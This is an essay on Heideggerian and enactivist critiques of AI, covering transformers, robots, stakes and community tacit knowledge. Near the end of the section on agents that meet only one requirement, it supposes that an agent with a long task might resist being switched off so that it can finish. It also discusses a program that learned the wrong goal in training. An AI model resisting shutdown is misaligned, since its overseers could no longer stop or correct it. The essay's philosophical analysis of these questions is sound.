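Several recent writers apply Heidegger to the *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) grants that transformers escape Dreyfus's objection, because they can pick out what is relevant without a rule. He argues that they still treat words only as present-at-hand, as objects with measurable properties, and not as ready-to-hand, as things a speaker uses without noticing.

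His evidence is the mathematics of attention, the part of the network that brings in information from other words. For each word *i*, the network computes a score *s* for every word *j* that it can draw on, by multiplying a list of numbers for *i* (its "query") with a list for *j* (its "key"). It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of word j = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …)

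Shakeri interprets this as requiring every word to be put in calculable form and compared with the others on one scale. He calls this reading an "interpretive mapping" and does not claim that the formula is literally what Heidegger described.

This is a reasonable account of the formula, but it does not follow as an account of what a language model agent does. A physiologist can describe a carpenter's nerve cells entirely in terms of voltages and concentrations, and nothing in that description is ready-to-hand. But the carpenter is not dealing with voltages. The description is present-at-hand to the physiologist, and it leaves open how the hammer figures in the carpenter's work. Similarly, the calculation of shares is an object of study for an engineer, but it does not follow that words are objects of study for the agent.

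Shakeri's claim is also hard to reconcile with another that he takes from Heidegger, that machines have no world. Something is present-at-hand only if it shows up that way *to someone*. If nothing shows up to a transformer, then words are neither ready-to-hand nor present-at-hand to it.

The way models handle words also gives some reason to doubt the claim. If models inspected words as objects, they should be good at reporting the words' properties. But for years models could write fluently about strawberries while miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry", because they receive text in chunks rather than letter by letter. They could usually count correctly if they spelled the word out first. Similarly, an agent that reads "file not found" and goes looking for the file is responding to what the words are about, not studying the words.

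Other readers of Heidegger draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Violent Hermeneutics* finds a parallel between a transformer's associations and what Heidegger called the "as" relation, in which we take something *as* a hammer or *as* a door. *Being-in-the-World-Model*, from a newsletter by millermanschool, argues that language models may be closer to what Heidegger meant by "world" than systems that learn physics. Pafla and colleagues describe how researchers can impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries, a danger that applies to all such readings. Because the same formula has been used to support three different conclusions, those conclusions probably come from the readers.

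### Can a transformer decline to answer?

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) claims that a transformer has "no option to suspend, defer, or abstain" because it must always produce a next piece of text. Where a person would stop because something made no sense, the model carries on fluently and makes something up. If the paper is right, a transformer could never have a registered breakdown.

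Ackermann and Emanuilov sort such errors by Heidegger's categories and illustrate them with outputs from GPT-4, released in 2023. When told that the flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, the model placed the flashlight on the shelf. When asked to continue a sentence about a man who had forgotten his umbrella, it had him reach for sunscreen because the forecast was for heavy rain. They think errors like these occur because the model lacks Heidegger's practical looking-around, or a stable sense of how pieces of equipment belong together.

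The flashlight answer is clearly wrong, but one output for each of seven categories cannot show that errors cluster where the theory predicts. Some of the examples are not errors. In one, John meets Sarah at the station, and GPT-4 has him give her an assignment she had asked for by email, which is dull but possible. The paper does describe a proper way to test its predictions, which is to build a set of questions for each category.

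The argument about abstaining wrongly equates producing text with giving an answer. A witness who has to respond to every question can still say "I don't know", and a model can output the same words. Ackermann and Emanuilov add that training often rewards complete answers and penalises refusals. That is a good explanation of why models make up answers, but it places the cause in training, which developers can change, rather than in the transformer.

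They would count an agent's tools and records as "scaffolding" that hides the transformer's limits without removing them. This is fair as a claim about the transformer, but the tools and records are part of the agent. An agent that looks for the flashlight on the shelf, does not find it and then looks in the drawer has recovered from its mistake, whatever the transformer would have written without a chance to look.

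### What a failure can prove

Experienced golfers also putt badly when they have to attend to their swing, and nobody concludes that they do not know how to putt. A single failure therefore proves very little about tacit knowledge, in people or machines. A failure is informative when it recurs, when a small and irrelevant change triggers it, and when it persists even though the system has time to correct it. The Go defeats meet all three conditions fairly well, while the flashlight answer, on its own, meets none.

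Even a good exposing failure has to be weighed against the agent's successes. The watermark explained many of the classifier's correct answers, so finding it gave people reason to stop crediting the classifier for them. But the rings explain none of KataGo's ordinary victories, and KataGo must have learned a lot about Go to win those games. Its defeats show only that what it learned about the safety of groups is narrower than the rule people would naturally credit it with. On Davies's account, we could say it tacitly knows a rule that covers most groups but not large rings.

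Ryle would care more about what happens after the failure. The contest was unfair to KataGo in one respect, because the attacker could practise indefinitely against an opponent that never changed. A human champion who had to play thousands of games without remembering any of them might also have a weakness that a patient opponent could find. But human champions remember their games, so after losing one ring of stones they would watch for others, including rings of a different size, without a developer's help.

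## Whether coping needs a body and something at stake

A human champion who lost a ring of stones to a weak player would remember it partly because losing hurts. KataGo has no body, and nothing suggests that losing is bad for it. Critics of artificial intelligence have used these two facts in separate arguments that machines cannot cope skilfully.

The *body requirement* is that an agent must have a body that moves among things and registers the results. The *stakes requirement* is that something must matter to the agent, so that things can go well or badly for it. These requirements are distinct, though easy to confuse because people and animals usually meet both. A person with almost total paralysis may still care a great deal how things go. A welding robot in a car factory moves all day without caring how its work turns out.

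### Why relevance might depend on a body

Dreyfus (1972) argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that people's expectation of the whole determines what the details are, and that they don't build up the whole from neutral details. For example, a hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Similarly, someone who reaches for water during a meal and gets milk by mistake tastes neither at first. They then guess "milk" rather than "gasoline" because the meal has already narrowed down what the liquid could be.

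Following Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that such expectations belong to the body. To feel silk, a person must learn to move their hand in a certain way, and until then they get only confused sensations. Once the hand is ready to move that way, they don't have to work out which sensations are relevant. The same readiness lets them recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or even a look. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to compare a list of visible traits with a list of tangible ones, whereas a person only has to notice whether dealing with the thing is going well.

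He also thought that geometry made movement hard for robots. An itchy spot on our back may be close to our ear in measured distance, but we reach for the two in completely different ways. An engineer has to program a robot arm to calculate these movements, and in ping-pong it must finish calculating before the ball arrives.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, had already replied to an earlier version of the ping-pong argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that whether a given arm can intercept a ball is a routine technical problem, to which Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty "simply cannot be relevant". Merleau-Ponty had shown that crude behaviourist models do not fit people, but this does not limit robots, because computers need not conform to those models. Papert also objected to drawing conclusions about machines from how skill feels. We cannot learn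 from introspection how a machine must work to get the same result, and we learn little from it even about our own brains. For example, he saw no sign of the mosaic in his retina when he looked at a clear blue sky.

Papert was right that a machine could play ping-pong. In 2024 David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. But Papert's reply concerns only what machines can do, and he explicitly set aside whether a machine that played well would have anything like our experience of playing.

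Dreyfus himself described a way to acquire a skill without geometry. Someone waves a hand at random and happens to touch something, which satisfies a need to deal with things. They can then repeat the movement to touch something, following no principle except "Do that again." This is also a fair description of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. D'Ambrosio and colleagues used it to train their robot. The engineer's reward replaces the person's need. The robot already has an arm, so whether this replacement loses anything depends on whether coping requires something at stake.

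### Brooks's robots and Pengi

In 1986, Dreyfus gave a talk at MIT on why artificial intelligence researchers should study *Being and Time*. That same year Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, published his argument for sensor-driven robots, based on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself." Brooks thought these robots could handle the frame problem because they stored no description of the world that could go out of date.

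Brooks denied that he had got the idea from Heidegger, but Phil Agre and David Chapman openly drew on Heidegger's work. Their program Pengi played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented roles, such as, roughly, "the block I could kick now", rather than labelling each block and recording where it was, as an ordinary program would. Different blocks could fill a role at different times, and Pengi treated them all alike. Agre meant the roles to correspond to Heidegger's ready-to-hand and labelled objects to the present-at-hand. Dreyfus later admitted that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger better than he had. Dreyfus had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of things, namely equipment, whereas Agre saw that it concerns what something is *for* at the moment.

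Dreyfus nevertheless concluded in 2007 that this "Heideggerian AI" had failed. He complained that Brooks's antlike robots responded only to fixed features, and the same complaint applied to Pengi. A rule dictated what Pengi did whenever a block in the right role came close, and the program never learned. The designers of these machines had decided in advance what could be relevant, so the machines avoided the frame problem without solving it. Brooks went on to work on a humanoid robot called Cog, which Dreyfus says reached none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Daniel Dennett, who was also involved, blamed Cog's failure on a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus's brother Stuart had compared earlier hopes of this kind to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon, since an early success need not lead to the final goal.

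Dreyfus thought these machines lacked the effect of experience on perception. When people learn their way around a city, the streets come to look different to them, and what they notice next depends on what they noticed before. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the *intentional arc*. Dreyfus's list of what a machine would need for this mixes two requirements, a body ("ways of moving") and something at stake ("needs, desires, pleasures, pains"). Engineers have since made great progress with movement, and hardly any of it has involved needs or pains.

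### Robots that learn from the web

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movement commands for a robot. Developers usually start with a network trained on text and pictures from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. In 2023 Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one such model, RT-2, with objects, backgrounds and surroundings absent from its robot recordings. It succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier model. When the researchers asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock.

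A carpenter without a hammer might also use a rock. Pengi could only fill roles that its programmers had written, whereas nobody had told RT-2 that a rock could be a hammer. RT-2 had learned this from people's writing and photographs, not from hammering. The web training gave it no new movements, so its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot recordings.

Homes are a harder test because their furniture varies. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as tidying a bedroom or cleaning a kitchen, which could take 10 to 15 minutes. The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about a hundred, the model did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a version that had trained in that home. It still made many mistakes, but that was more than a year ago, and robots may have improved since. This was already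 far from Brooks's ants, because the robot had to deal with cupboards and crockery that nobody had described to it.

These results reverse the order that both Dreyfus and Brooks expected. They thought "higher" intelligence rests on the lower abilities to perceive things and move among them, which we share with animals. RT-2's developers trained it on language and pictures first and added movement afterwards. A body therefore seems unnecessary for judging that a rock will do as a hammer, though a human or robot body still has to supply the somatic knowledge of how to pick it up.

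In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs suggest that people's use of language is bound up with their experience and activities, and that this leaves patterns in what they write. A model can learn these patterns and rearrange them into text that makes sense to us without having had the experience. Durt and colleagues think critics such as Dreyfus wrongly assumed that humanlike behaviour requires a humanlike mind, which seemed harmless only while computers did not behave like people. They add that text reflects only part of what people mean, which fits RT-2's failure to learn new movements from the web.

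Some recent writers still argue that intelligence in general requires a body. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that physical limits, metabolic demands and the link between sensing and moving are part of what intelligence is. Part of its evidence is that robots trained in simulation do less well in the real world, even when engineers randomly vary the simulated physics, because no finite set of simulations covers everything. But people who learned to drive on dry roads also do less well on ice. The evidence supports only the much weaker claim that practice in the real world helps. D'Ambrosio's robot learned its strokes largely in simulation and still beat people at a real table.

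In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) make the more modest claim that intelligence requires *grounding*, a connection between symbols and what the symbols are about. They hold that a body, real or simulated, is only one way to get it. This view fits software agents rather well. An agent without a body can still open a file and find it empty, so the file name is connected to something that can prove the agent wrong.

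### Giving a damn

Durt and colleagues asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about people's experiences of the Covid pandemic. It replied that it had been feeling more anxious and having "more intrusive thoughts about the virus". The answer would pass for a participant's, but GPT-3 could not catch the virus. Giving it a robot body would not obviously have helped, since robots cannot catch Covid either.

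The philosopher John Haugeland thought this sort of gap was the main problem with the field. "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn," he wrote in 1979. One of his examples, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, is about a friend whose pet white rat followed her around campus. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she could not move without crushing it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

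Haugeland asked how to translate a passage about a sheepish woman into German, which has different words for "sheepish" in the sense of simple, stupid or bashful. Choosing the right word depends on seeing that the woman was embarrassed. He argued that only someone with a sense of self that can be awkwardly compromised could see this, so a computer without such a sense would choose badly.

Current language models normally translate such stories correctly and can explain why the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland's claim has failed as a prediction, for much the same reason that Dreyfus's did. People have written a lot about embarrassment, and a model can learn from that writing which word fits.

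Haugeland distinguished several ways in which understanding a sentence depends on something larger, such as common sense or the plot of a story. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, grants that models now cope with these but defends Haugeland anyway. ChatGPT, for example, correctly takes "it" to mean the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". But Lemelin reads caring as Heidegger's *care*, the way in which a person's own life is an issue for them, and holds that it changes what all the other abilities are rather than adding one more. On his reading, a system that does not care is not reading at all, even badly.

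This protects the claim from the counterexamples but weakens the argument for it. Haugeland's story about the rat was persuasive because it seemed to show a mistake that an uncaring translator would make. If such a translator makes no mistake, the story no longer supports the requirement, and Lemelin has to rely on Heidegger's account of human existence instead. That account may well be true of people, but someone impressed by the translation would dispute that everything that reads must exist in the same way.

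Shakeri keeps more of the original ambition by arguing that the lack of care explains actual limitations. He thinks that systems without care cannot challenge their own goals or ask whether optimising is appropriate at all. But a current model asked to raise a school's test scores may well respond that teaching to the test would defeat the purpose. The model cannot step outside its training, but we do not conclude that people never question their goals just because they cannot step outside natural selection.

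### Living things and their norms

Haugeland set a high standard. He had in mind a being that cares who it is and can feel guilt or self-respect, which would exclude most animals. *Enactivists*, who hold that minds arise from the activity of living things, set a lower standard that even bacteria can meet.

A thirsty animal looks for water, but a river that is drying up does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains this difference by *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops. Some things therefore help it to keep going and others threaten it, and Heylighen takes this to be the origin of good and bad. Evolution has also given animals internal stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, can make an animal spit out a berry before it is poisoned.

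Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, turn this approach into three conditions for being an agent, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets them all:

1. **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium makes its own membrane.
2. **Normativity.** Sustaining itself gives the system norms. Sugar is good for the bacterium, and a chemical that dissolves its membrane is bad.
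3. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its dealings with the world. The bacterium swims, whereas a hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed has not acted, even if the turn does them good.

They argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. It does not make or maintain itself, its training objective comes from outside, and it runs no risk of falling apart if it answers badly. They grant that it can partly meet the third when a program runs it in a loop, because its own output then shapes what it does next.

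They say that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, and they take this as evidence that it has no norms of its own. This claim is out of date, because models trained to reason often stop and correct themselves, but the argument from self-maintenance does not depend on it.

### From no metabolism to nothing at stake

The enactivist case against language models can be set out as follows:

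1. Something matters to a system only if the system has norms of its own.
2. A system has norms of its own only if it has to sustain itself by what it does.
3. A language model does not have to sustain itself by what it does.
4. So nothing matters to a language model.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the second premise. The first is close to a definition, and the third is true of a model's weights, which stay on the disk whatever the model outputs.

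One reason people give for this view is that a machine's goals come from its makers. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) contrasts an organism's inherent drive with the "imposed calculation" of a trained system, whose weights change only to reduce an error that someone else defined. But animals don't choose their goals either. Natural selection shaped their dislike of bitter berries, for example, by eliminating animals without that dislike.

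Training also does not always give a program the goal its trainers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. The researchers had rewarded it for getting the coin, but it had learned to go right. Nobody had chosen that goal, so in one sense it was the program's own. That does not mean reaching the end mattered to the program. The example shows only that calling a program's goals "imposed" does not correctly describe what the program lacks.

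Enactivists have a better reply, which is that the animal is in danger now and the program is not, wherever their goals came from. The second premise then depends on precariousness, and we can test that by imagining a precarious machine. Suppose that a robot has to find a socket before its battery runs out, and that an empty battery permanently erases its memory. The robot now has to act to sustain itself, but few people would say that this alone gives it something to care about, any more than they would say that a phone cares when it dims its screen to save power.

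An enactivist would answer that the robot does not produce itself, since its parts came from a factory. Suppose, then, that engineers simulate a bacterium in detail, with a membrane that decays unless the cell takes in simulated sugar. Inside the simulation, the cell does produce itself. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine* objects to similar cases that nothing is at stake for the hardware in whether the program survives. But nothing is at stake for the carbon atoms in a real bacterium either, so if this ruled out norms for the whole system, it would rule them out for every living thing.

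People also care about many things that have nothing to do with staying alive, and some go on hunger strike for them. Barandiaran and Almendros account for this by saying that norms can come from a self-sustaining network of habits, because each time we act on a habit we strengthen it and become a little more the sort of person who has it. For example, they say they want to write well about language models because they think of themselves as philosophers.

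This amendment is sensible, but it means that lacking a metabolism no longer rules machines out. The question is now whether a machine could have self-sustaining habits. A model with fixed weights cannot, since nothing it does changes what it is disposed to do next time. An agent that keeps notes on how it works, acts on them and rewrites them comes closer, because a practice recorded there lasts only as long as the agent keeps it up. It is unclear whether an agent could ever care about such a practice, and nobody has given a test for this.

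It is therefore unproven that nothing matters to a system without a metabolism. There is also no good evidence that anything matters to a language model. Fluent talk of worry or hope is poor evidence because, as Durt and colleagues' survey answer illustrates, a model can learn that talk from people who did worry and hope. The most reasonable view at present is that a language model probably has nothing at stake, because we lack evidence that it does, rather than because anyone has shown that it can't.

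### When an agent meets only one requirement

A household robot has a body and, probably, nothing at stake. If it can reliably clean unfamiliar kitchens, recovering when a drawer sticks and finding another cloth when the first is missing, then by Ryle's standard it knows how to clean kitchens. Whether it copes in Dreyfus's sense depends on what he meant by the "tension" that draws a skilled person towards a better grip on their situation. If tension has to be a feeling of things getting better or worse, the robot copes only if it feels something.

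Dreyfus gave some reason to doubt that the pull has to be felt. He admitted that people often notice no pull at all. He compared their sensitivity to an airport beacon that guides a pilot but sends no warning while the plane is on course. Engineers can build a signal that grows as a robot's grip gets worse. If an unfelt signal is enough for a person when coping is going well, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for a robot.

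If something mattered to an agent without a body, the agent could cope with files and conversations and would have its own reasons to find some things more relevant than others. Its knowledge of how to ride a bicycle would still be second-hand, like that of an instructor who had never ridden one. Its sense of relevance might also suit people less well. A language model finds the right things relevant because, as Heylighen points out, it has absorbed human values from what people wrote. Similarly, an estate agent can tell which house would suit a family without wanting to live there. An artificial agent with needs of its own might weigh them against the family's.

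Heylighen concludes that because language models have no drive of their own, they have no motive to preserve themselves or to dominate anyone. The absence of stakes isn't enough to support this conclusion. A chess program defends its king although nothing matters to it, because losing the king means losing the game. An agent with a long task might similarly resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from finishing the task.

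## Knowledge that lives in a community

Since 1990 Harry Collins has argued that computers fall short because nobody can bring them up in a community. He thought that critics who blamed the lack of a body had misidentified the problem. Part of his evidence is his own career as a sociologist who spent 45 years among physicists looking for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. He learned to discuss their work just by talking with them. If he is right, a machine could learn much of what a community knows without a body, but it would have to take part in the community's conversation.

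### Salutes and greetings

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished two kinds of action. People can repeat a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a military salute, by repeating the same movement. In a *polimorphic* action, such as a greeting, they have to change the movement to suit the social setting. Someone who shakes a colleague's hand and says "How do you do?" every time they pass in the corridor has greeted the colleague once, and after that is joking, hostile or unwell.

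A machine can copy a salute, but to greet people properly it would need to know what counts as the same action in a new setting. No list of movements can specify this, and the community that sets the standard can change it without announcing it. Collins therefore regards *collective* tacit knowledge, the kind that a community holds, as the hard case for machines.

The distinction explains what a machine would have to learn, but not why it couldn't learn it. Language models already vary their greetings, and a model that drafts a letter of condolence won't normally open it with "Hi there!" In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne (2026) grant that neural networks come much closer than earlier programs to being part of human society, and they count the networks' success as a success for the sociology of knowledge. They now argue that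 the networks still lack what people say to one another and do not write down.

### What the laser builders picked up

Collins's study of laser builders shows how such knowledge spreads. The laser needed a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, with a lead running to the upper electrode. A circuit diagram shows the lead as a line whose length means nothing. A scientist working from the diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. A scientist who had spent time with a successful group would copy its arrangement and mount the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, even if the scientist had never thought about inductance, a wire's opposition to sudden changes in current.

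Physicists later understood the difference and wrote it down. Collins therefore classes this knowledge as relational tacit knowledge, so the case doesn't show that anything is permanently out of a machine's reach. The first successful builder had no working group to visit, so contact with one was not the only possible route. Collins and Thorne think that whoever invented the inverted mounting probably had inductance in mind. An agent that could build and test lasers might find the short lead by trial and error.

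Collins and Thorne conclude that a learner with only the written record will always be somewhat behind, however much of the old tacit knowledge has since reached print. As a science advances, scientists keep introducing new practices, which spread by talk and example before anyone writes about them.

### Setting a paper aside

Scientists also have to decide what not to read. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard type of detector, in which light travels through a vacuum. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent praised its text, equations and figures. The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further.

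The physicists gave several reasons. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of achievement. The journal's authors seemed mostly to cite one another. The style was wrong, and attacks on relativity were past their "sell-by date". Collins added that training had taught the physicists where to direct their attention. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgements as tacit.

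The physicists did tell Collins their reasons, though, and a program with a citation database could check several of them. It is harder to state how much each reason should count. Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper cites Collins so often that a strict limit on self-citation might rule it out. Physicists also make exceptions. Joe Weber had earned their respect, and they gave serious attention to his claim that metal-bar detectors were orders of magnitude more sensitive than people had believed. One respondent mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

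Collins and Thorne concede that a language model might reach similar verdicts from written sources alone. They do not report giving the fringe paper to a model, so the study is evidence about how physicists decide but doesn't test whether a model would decide differently. They did ask a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model answered no, but that verdict has been in print for years. A better test would use new fringe papers that nobody had discussed, mixed with unorthodox papers that physicists had thought worth reading.

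### A goat after the apocalypse

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave models a variation on the Monty Hall problem that they believed nobody had discussed in print. In the original problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should switch, because the car is behind A with probability 1/3 and behind B with probability 2/3.

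In the new version, the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game with boxes. All 20 models advised the contestant to switch. Collins and Thorne also obtained ten usable answers from people, and all ten considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Goats give milk and meat, and there may be no petrol. If *c* is the value of the car and *g* the value of a goat, then

value of switching − value of staying = (⅔c + ⅓g) − (⅓c + ⅔g) = (c − g)/3

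so the contestant should switch only if the car is worth more. The models had the probabilities right but took it for granted that everyone wants the car. They had not simply overlooked the apocalypse, since seven of them mentioned it. Claude even referred to limited resources before adding that the mathematics stayed the same.

People did worse on the probabilities, and two of the ten thought the car was equally likely to be in either remaining box. One wanted to switch to box C, where the host had just revealed a goat.

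Collins and Thorne received 14 replies and rejected four. Two respondents gave no explanation, and the other two got caught up in disputing the standard solution. One of the rejected replies was just "yes", which is what someone who ignored the apocalypse would say, so the selection may have removed people who answered as the models did. But it cannot explain the whole difference, because even if all four had ignored the goat's value, ten of the 14 people considered it and none of the 20 models did. If we assigned those ten answers at random among all 34 respondents, the chance that all ten would go to people is about 1 in 130,000.

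That figure treats the models as 20 separate respondents, but they were hardly separate. Six were versions of ChatGPT, four were versions of Google's Gemini, and all 20 had learned from much the same text.

More seriously, the people and the models did not face the same question. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people. Anyone who then hears the question again with an apocalypse added will wonder why it was added. The models had no such hint. Their prompt also said that the survivors had agreed to play "the Monty Hall game", in which the aim is to win the car, so the models' advice was correct if we read the prompt as an exercise in probability. One respondent, who finished with "It's about context, innit?", may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

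The models are also more than a year and a half old, and the best current ones are much stronger. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the puzzle differently within a year or two, because their paper would by then have put the goat's value into print. The original question is therefore useless for a retest, since they would count failure as support for their view and attribute success to their paper's publication. A retest would need an unpublished variation, preferably a new one each time.

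Collins has already tried something close to this, and the result doesn't fit his argument. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions answered correctly, and Collins and Thorne presume that the models had picked up the answer from discussion on the internet or that developers had added it by hand. Collins then made the doors opaque again but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT dealt with this "perfectly", although probably nobody had written about that version. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The obvious explanation is that the model had learned something more general than the answer about glass, such as that a contestant may have other evidence about what is behind the doors.

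### Answers by rote

Models sometimes answer a familiar puzzle instead of the one they were asked. Collins and Thorne discuss two examples from Nikhil Anand, who tested GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. In the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's well-known thought experiment, a cat in a closed box has an even chance of surviving. Anand told the model that the cat was already dead when it went into the box, and asked for the probability that it would be alive a day later. The model answered 50%.

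His other example came from a puzzle in which a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, taking one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat with the cabbage. Anand removed the wolf and the cabbage. The farmer then only has to row across with the goat, but GPT-4o produced a plan with unnecessary return trips.

Collins and Thorne call this *overshadowing*, because there is so much text about the original puzzle that it obscures the change. Ryle would have called it a habit. People have such habits too, though few would miss that the cat was dead. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and most said two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's.

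As Collins and Thorne note, we could describe the answers about the apocalypse in the same way, but then the experiment is weaker evidence about collective knowledge. A model might know that survivors would want milk and meat, but fail to use this because the standard solution came first. The missing control is to ask the same models, without mentioning any game, whether a survivor would rather have a goat or a car. If they said "a goat", they had absorbed this common sense from people and had failed only to recognise that it was relevant here. Such a failure would not have surprised Dreyfus, who thought that relevance was the real problem.

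### What practice leaves in writing

Collins's argument depends on the idea that what a community leaves unsaid does not get into its writing. But people use writing to do more than state what they know. They also greet each other, apologise, tease newcomers, argue with referees and brush off cranks. A large collection of such writing contains these practices as well as descriptions of them, so a model trained on it may learn, without ever reading a definition of a fringe paper, how physicists dismiss one. Deep Blue drew on grandmasters' know-how in this way through its store of games.

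Collins and Thorne partly allow for this, since they treat emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation. Much of this conversation is private, but people also hold long technical debates in public forums and on mailing lists. The argument therefore depends on a sharper boundary between what a community says and what it writes than there is.

The laser example shows the limit of this reply. Nobody had a reason to record the length of the lead before anyone knew it mattered, and a model cannot learn a detail from text if it left no trace in the text. A model trained on writing is likely to learn much of the unstated knowledge that people use when working with words, but it will learn less of what they use when working with equipment or in unrecorded conversation.

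Collins and Thorne also say that models have no access to experts' conversations because nobody invites them. This is changing, and the commentator Zvi, in *AI #195*, lists a new feature that lets Claude join meetings. Collins and Thorne foresaw something of the kind, and even suggest that a model placed among gravitational-wave physicists might pick up understanding as Collins did. But they think it would need exposure in the right order. Collins never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, and he thinks his judgement of papers suffers for it. A model with fixed weights has a further handicap, because it can keep notes from a meeting but does not form new habits there.

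They also worry about which conversations a model would learn from. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and this keeps out most bad ideas. If developers trained models on a vast amount of ordinary speech, they would have no comparable way to decide whose talk should count. That is a good reason to choose carefully what models learn from, but it doesn't show that models would fail to learn from a well-chosen group.

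### Proofs that nobody had written

Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written record does not discuss. They also write that models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer". Elsewhere they are more cautious and say they do not deny that better designs and training methods improve models. The AI proofs of late 2026 are a hard test for the bolder statements.

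On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. No human had written these proofs before, so the models cannot have copied them.

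Collins and Thorne could answer that only the answers were new, since mathematicians had already discussed both conjectures at length in print. Their claim about new kinds of questions would then hold as worded, but this would not rescue their explanation of progress, which is that models improve because people have written down more of the answers.

They have a better defence in an exception they make themselves. They call a science *hypernormal* when its practitioners agree so completely about methods and assumptions that only time and resources limit progress, and they give molecular biology as an example. They see no reason why machines that learn to win games with fixed rules should not contribute to such a science. Mathematics seems to qualify in one respect, because a proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules to every step, so nobody has to be persuaded that the steps are valid.

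But they also say that progress in a hypernormal science needs no creativity, and it would be strange to say this of a proof whose main idea is a new construction. They have to drop either the exception or the condition about creativity, and dropping the condition is more sensible. The exception could then cover any field with an exact test of success, including the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which have definite goals even though nobody had discussed them in print.

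The narrower claim that models have trouble where a community's judgement is the only test is still plausible, because here, as with AlphaProof, people had already judged the conjectures worth proving.

### Judging research

Several groups tested this sort of judgement in 2026. In *TASTE*, published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked whether models could tell which research proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, such as a complaint that defences keep scoring well in tests and then failing in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers working on each prompt. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

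The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair they had not talked to. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as chance would predict. They clearly shared a standard only in judgements they had discussed and felt sure about. This gives Collins some support, because conversation seems to have sharpened the standard. But some of the disagreements it cleared up were mundane, such as one person having misread a proposal.

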